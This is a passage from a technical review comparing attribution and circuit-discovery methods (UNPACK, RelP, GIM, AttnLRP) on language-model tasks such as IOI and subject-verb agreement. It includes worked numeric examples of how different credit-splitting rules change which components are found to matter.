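| "Alice" scores above every other token | 1–21% | 51–97% |

On both measures, even the weakest three-branch variant beats the best key-only variant. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the information that key-only variants leave out. That is plausible, since the S-Inhibition heads act through the Name Movers' queries, and a method that follows only keys misses this effect.

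In the second row, variants that follow the same three branches differ by up to 46 points, more than the 30 points between the best key-only variant and the worst three-branch one. Following all three branches therefore does not reliably put "Alice" first, and the other choices in the method matter about as much.

The first token probably accounts for much of the spread. Attention heads often place a large weight on this token while copying almost nothing from it. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.6 and "Alice" a weight of 0.4, and their values contribute 0.01 and 1 along the direction of the head's output. Dividing credit by attention weight alone gives the first token 60%. Output-aligned weighting multiplies each weight by the value's contribution, which gives the first token 1.5%.

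A revised version of the paper measures the difference on 50 IOI prompts. With attention weights and activations alone, the first token received 28.9% of the positive credit on average and ranked highest on 32% of the prompts. With output-aligned weighting, it received 18.8% and never ranked highest. On passages from The Pile, the first token ranked highest in only 4% of cases even without output-aligned weighting, so IOI prompts exaggerate the problem. The problem hardly affects the first row of the table, which compares only the two names and where the three-branch variants agree.

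The comparison also can't show how much the queries contributed. Moving from keys only to all three branches adds queries and values at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. A variant with keys and values but no queries would separate their effects.

Scoring only the keys may be enough to find influential components in general, even if it fails to explain a particular answer. Chen and colleagues scored components in five Pythia models by their effect on the keys of all later heads. They then removed each component from the inputs of the later attention layers, which changes queries, keys and values together, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between the key-only score and the damage was between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. A component that writes strongly to keys presumably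 tends to write strongly to queries and values too.

The IOI comparison also scores a method by how often it gives the most credit to the word that researchers already knew was the answer. But the model names "Alice" because "Bob" appears twice, so a faithful method could reasonably give the most credit to the second "Bob". A variant that puts "Alice" first on 97% of prompts therefore isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the network than one that does so on 51%.

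One test in the revised version doesn't depend on a known answer. On 300 sentences from The Pile, Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens first, then repeated the test removing the lowest-scoring ones first, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066, and CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights, 0.049. Crediting queries and keys appears to help here. But Information Flow Routes, an older method, scored 0.084 even though its scores don't depend on which word the model predicts, so the test is weak evidence about how to divide the credit for a particular answer.

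### Recovering known connections

The connections in the published IOI circuit provide a more direct test of the branches. Chen and colleagues started the recursion at the receiving heads instead of at the answer, and ranked the earlier heads by their credit in each branch. They left out the heads in the earliest layer.

The table gives the median rank of the expected type of head and how often that type appeared. Bold marks the branch that path patching had identified.

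| Sending and receiving heads | Key | Query | Value | All branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition to Name Mover | 10th, 48% | **1st, 100%** | not found | 4th, 100% |
| Duplicate Token to S-Inhibition | 4th, 91% | 13th, 35% | **1st, 95%** | 2nd, 97% |
| Induction to S-Inhibition | 5th, 93% | 3rd, 66% | **2nd, 96%** | 4th, 96% |
| Previous Token to Induction | **3rd, 98%** | 10th, 36% | 9th, 88% | 4th, 98% |

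In every row, the expected heads rank highest in the branch that the circuit specifies. This is clearest for the S-Inhibition heads, which someone inspecting only the Name Movers' keys would miss in about half of the runs and usually rank around tenth in the rest. Summing the branches before ranking also hides some of the structure, since the S-Inhibition heads drop from first to fourth.

These results are better evidence for keeping the branches separate than for weighting them equally. The weight multiplies every share in a branch by the same number, so it can't change the ranking within that branch at the receiving head, and it affects only the last column.

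A high rank doesn't establish a connection either. The Duplicate Token heads appeared in the queries of the Induction heads in every run, with a median rank of first, but the published circuit has no such connection. The rankings also depend on excluding the earliest layer. When Chen and colleagues included it, the S-Inhibition heads fell to third in the Name Movers' queries and the Previous Token heads to seventh in the Induction heads' keys. Excluding that layer removes clutter, but it also removes two of the circuit's Duplicate Token heads.

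To find out which credit depended on the task, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on prompts in which no name repeats. The share of credit flowing into the S-Inhibition heads from one Duplicate Token head in layer 3 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while the share from a Duplicate Token head in the earliest layer rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. This comparison identifies the later head as specific to the task, but, like patching, it requires a second set of prompts that removes the task and keeps the rest of the sentence.

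They also checked connections in the circuit for the Greater-than task, in which the model has to name a later year. For each of four published claims about which components feed which, at least one of the expected components had a median rank in the top four, again with the earliest layer excluded. With that layer included, the median ranks for three of the four claims fell to about ninth or tenth. The rankings by branch therefore have some support beyond IOI, but the six variants were compared only on IOI.

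## How a change of rule changes the circuit

Suppose components A, B and C send 2, −3 and 0.5 to a ReLU neuron. The sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. Without B, it would output 2.5. The table gives each component's share under the main rules and its removal effect. The removal effect is the output with the component minus the output without it. By each measure, a component enters the circuit if its score is at least 0.5 in absolute value.

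| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, tangent or frozen gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| Order-averaging | 1 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | A, B |
| Part-alone, run on each component in turn | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | A, C |
| Removing one component at a time | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | B |

The same neuron yields four different circuits, depending on the rule. Under order-averaging, A raises the output by 2 when it is added before B, which happens in half of the orders, so its share is 1. Removing A changes nothing, because B keeps the neuron inactive with or without A.

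The part-alone shares add up to 2.5 although the output is 0, because the table collects the relevant half of three separate two-way splits. The rule only guarantees that the two halves of each split add up to the output. With A as the relevant part, for example, A gets 2 and B and C together get −2. If A and C together form the relevant part, they get 2.5 and B gets the remaining −2.5, which is the effect of removing B. So researchers can use the rule to find an inhibitor, but only if they make everything except the inhibitor the relevant part.

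The first row shows how a circuit can lose an inhibitor. A silent ReLU neuron sends nothing to the output, so a method that works backward has no credit to pass on to the input that silenced it. GELU reduces this problem when the neuron's total input is near zero. With the same three inputs, a GELU neuron outputs −0.15, and freezing its gate gives shares of 0.62, −0.93 and 0.15, which put A and B in the circuit. But a stronger inhibitor can get less credit. If B sent −6 instead of −3, its share would shrink to about −0.001.

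Removing components one at a time can also miss relevant components. Suppose a fourth component, D, also sends −3 to the ReLU neuron. Removing B or D alone leaves the neuron inactive, so neither enters the circuit. Order-averaging gives each of them −0.42, which also falls short of the threshold.

A common check on a circuit is to run it with everything else removed. With the original three components, the empty circuit, {A, B} and {B} all output 0, as the full neuron does, and only {A, C} fails. The check doesn't distinguish between the other three, because the empty circuit matches the neuron's output of 0 as well as a circuit that contains the cause of that output.

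### Relevance rules in place of slopes

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces its slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, this means freezing the normalizers and each activation's gate, such as the Φ(x) in GELU's xΦ(x). In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated feed-forward units, it also means halving the credit at each gate. The paper also lists a rule that freezes the attention weights, but its experiments don't use it.

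They tested the method on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, where the second prompt swaps the two names. For each pair, they patched activations from one prompt into the other and measured the change in logit difference. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the measured effects for five of the eight models. Each cell lists the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
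|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, with attention outputs in GPT-2 small the only exception. This is strong evidence that the new rules predict patching on this task better than plain slopes do. It's weaker evidence that the estimates are the right size, because halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much worse than those for the other models.

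Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules one at a time. But only two rules changed in GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from that model did not reduce attribution patching's errors in the residual stream. The frozen GELU gates may therefore account for most of the improvement. This inference combines two experiments that measured error differently, and freezing only the normalizers would test it directly.

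### When the rule changes the conclusion

A change of rule has altered a claim about language models themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each method they kept the highest-scoring neurons or features, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained.

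With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to perform equally well. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. A researcher who had tried only integrated gradients would have concluded that features give a more compact description.

The version of RelP that Arora and colleagues used also freezes the attention weights and halves credit at products, so the name covers two different sets of rules. Their comparison is not a clean test of the integrated gradients rule. According to their formula, each neuron moves from its value on an altered prompt to its real value while everything else stays fixed. Integrating a slope along such a path recovers the exact difference between the endpoints, so with enough steps the score would equal the effect of patching that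 neuron. They used only ten backward passes, far too few to move every neuron separately, so they presumably moved many neurons together. The method may have done worse because of this shortcut, or because ten steps are too few for an accurate average.

The choice of units had a larger effect than the choice of rule. Under integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of entries of the feed-forward layers' output vectors.

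Changing the rule hardly mattered in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which uses RelP to propose candidate neurons in Pythia-1B and then tests them causally. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both. The exact shares matter less when a causal test follows a broad first selection, because the rule only has to get the right neurons onto the list.

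According to the same study, there is "no clear unbiased choice" about whether to credit neurons for effects that pass through later feed-forward layers. Leaving those effects out gives too little credit to neurons that act through later neurons, but including them can credit both an early neuron and a later one for the same effect.

### Estimating what happens when several scores change

GIM, the method by Edin and colleagues that halves slopes at products, also freezes the normalizers and changes the slope of softmax. The softmax change addresses a problem they call attention self-repair. If two positions have similar values and high attention weights, lowering the attention score of one only moves weight to the other, so the head's output barely changes.

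Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the head outputs 0.991. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by only 0.009, but setting both high scores to zero lowers it by 0.324. The tangent rule gives each high score a share of 0.018, so the two shares add up to about a ninth of the joint effect.

GIM divides every score by 2, which raises the temperature, and recomputes the softmax before taking its slope. The weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With these weights and no further rescaling, the slope formula gives each high score a share of 0.12, for a total of 0.24. Order-averaging gives each high score 0.16 and accounts for the whole joint effect, but it requires recomputing the softmax for every subset of scores.

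Edin and colleagues ran GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and science questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The main score compares the performance of circuits of various sizes with that of the full model, and higher is better. The average score was 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching, and 0.27 for random circuits.

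GIM also scored higher than patching connections one at a time in two of the three cases where a patching score was available. Both were in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where GIM scored 2.02 to patching's 1.21 on IOI and 2.47 to 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. In GPT-2 small on IOI, patching scored slightly higher, at 2.30 to 2.24. So measuring each connection's effect exactly is not always the best way to choose a circuit. This makes sense because testing a circuit removes many connections at once, and effects measured one at a time don't include the interactions between them.

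A score above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, which they can do by leaving out components that work against the answer. On the benchmark's second score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM did about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on the first score comes from separating helpful components from harmful ones.

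The word-removal test that showed the value of halving also covered the other two changes. Edin and colleagues undid one change at a time and scored words instead of connections because that takes less computation. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction after removing the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so lower is better. The table averages their results over the same five models and six datasets.

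| Change undone | Loss of comprehensiveness | Increase in sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Halving at products | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Frozen normalizers | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Higher softmax temperature | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Halving and frozen normalizers, which were both existing rules, account for nearly all of the effect here. The higher temperature is the new rule, and undoing it lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 cases but raised it in nine. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using one of the five models on two of the six datasets, which may have slightly biased the results in its favour.

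Freezing the normalizers wasn't always better either. For Qwen-2.5 3B, unfreezing them raised comprehensiveness on five datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth, although sufficiency got worse on five of the six.

Edin and colleagues didn't run the circuit benchmark with single changes undone, but they expect these results to carry over to circuits because the slopes are the same. The expectation is reasonable for halving, which had a large effect everywhere. It's less certain for the softmax change, because self-repair might matter more for the connections into a head's queries and keys than for the overall ranking of words.

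### A ranking that reverses between model families

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Leila Arras and colleagues tested three methods on subject-verb agreement, where the subject determines the correct verb form. They collected about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in grammatical number. Each method divided the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms among the words, and the researchers checked how highly it ranked the subject.

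Two of the methods are AttnLRP and CP-LRP (LRP in the table). CP-LRP freezes the attention weights. The third method, ALTI-Logit, also freezes them, but it stops at each feed-forward layer instead of passing that layer's credit back to earlier positions.

The score is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
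|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not tested | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | not tested | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

Comparing LRP with AttnLRP comes close to isolating one decision, whether to pass credit through the attention weights. Freezing the weights works better in both GPT-2 models, while passing credit through them works better in the other four, by a wide margin in Llama. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the reversal. Their Llama examples show ALTI-Logit giving a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text marker, which could explain part of that method's drop. These results are a good reason to retest a rule that works in GPT-2 before using it in another model family.

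The labels used for evaluation affect the scores as much as the rules do. An earlier evaluation marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different subject, and reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. With corrected labels, Arras and colleagues found 0.81. The corrected labels come from an automatic parser, which also makes some mistakes.

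Another of their measures required the subject to have a positive share and every other word to have a share of zero or less. All three methods did worse than random guessing on it. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong, and they're probably right. The shares must add up to a positive logit difference, but words other than the subject can also support the correct verb.

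### What counts as a correct split

These studies use different standards of correctness, and each standard favours certain rules.

On IOI, including the Negative Name Movers raises a method's score when its circuit is compared with the one researchers found by hand, but lowers its main score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The two tests can therefore rank two methods in opposite orders, even on the same task and model.

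The result of patching depends on what replaces the original activation. Swapping two names probably changes the direction of the residual stream more than its length. If the length stays the same, freezing the normalizer predicts the normalized vector exactly. For example, changing the stream from (3, 4) to (4, 3) changes the output of RMSNorm by (0.28, −0.28), as freezing predicts, while the tangent rule predicts (0.32, −0.24). But changing it from (3, 4) to (0, 4) also changes its length. The output then changes by (−0.85, 0.28), while freezing predicts (−0.85, 0). The RelP experiment, which swapped names, was therefore an easier test for frozen normalizers than Baroni and colleagues' comparison, which removed whole heads.

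Tests that delete words, such as the one in *DePass*, use only the ranking of the shares. They usually remove many words together, which suits rules that estimate joint effects. Removing one word at a time can favour a different rule. In experiments by You and colleagues with BERT on film reviews, different treatments of attention did best on the two kinds of test.

Scoring a method against grammatical labels assumes that the model relies on the word a linguist would point to. Jumelet and colleagues found that an LSTM defaulted to singular verbs, partly because of its biases. A method that correctly reported this would give a singular subject little credit, so it would score lower on a test like that of Arras and colleagues, in which about a third of the correct verbs are singular. The same problem affected UNPACK's six variants on IOI, where the label was the answer itself.

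Running the circuit alone isn't a neutral test either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method from different random starts. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at the task on new prompts. In one group of such pairs, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A rule could therefore score best on a benchmark because its circuits fit the test prompts and their replacement values.

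### Must a decomposition predict an intervention?

Someone defending a splitting rule can reply that a decomposition describes how the parts combined in one run, whereas an intervention shows what would happen in a different run. On this view, it isn't a mistake for order-averaging to give A a share of 1 in the silent neuron, even though removing A has no effect, because A did raise the neuron's input and B lowered it by more.

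*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives two reasons to take this seriously, although it is about interventions, not splitting rules. The first is that interventions miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, like the two inhibitors B and D. Edin and colleagues make the same point with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal, stopping one soldier doesn't save him, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither caused his death.

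Second, dependence isn't always transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Removing the boulder therefore shows only its total effect on survival, which is zero. A signed decomposition can also show the contributions that cancel, for example −1 through the danger and +1 through the ducking.

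Mueller also shows that a circuit can miss relevant components when every component has to affect the final output. A previous study had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing in its circuit fed into that feature. When Mueller explained the feature's own activation instead of the final prediction, he found earlier features that detected numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. However, this kind of search can add many components, some of which only reflect the format of the test prompts.

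The reply is right that no single intervention has to be the standard. But it shouldn't exempt a decomposition from every test, because shares that add up exactly can still be useless, as Chen and colleagues found when they removed the floor from UNPACK. At a single ReLU or GELU neuron, each rule does predict the result of some experiment:

- The part-alone share is the output when the researcher removes everything else.
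- The order-averaging share is the average change when the part joins the others in random order.
- The frozen-gate share is the change when the researcher removes the part but holds the gate at its original value.
- The tangent share is the effect of a very small change in the part, scaled up to the part's full size.

Researchers who publish a decomposition could name the experiment that matches their rule and run it on the whole network. A rule that matches the experiment at each neuron may not match it over several layers, since even order-averaging gave different shares for the squared ReLU when applied step by step. But the test would measure how much error builds up across layers, without penalizing the rule for failing to predict a different intervention.
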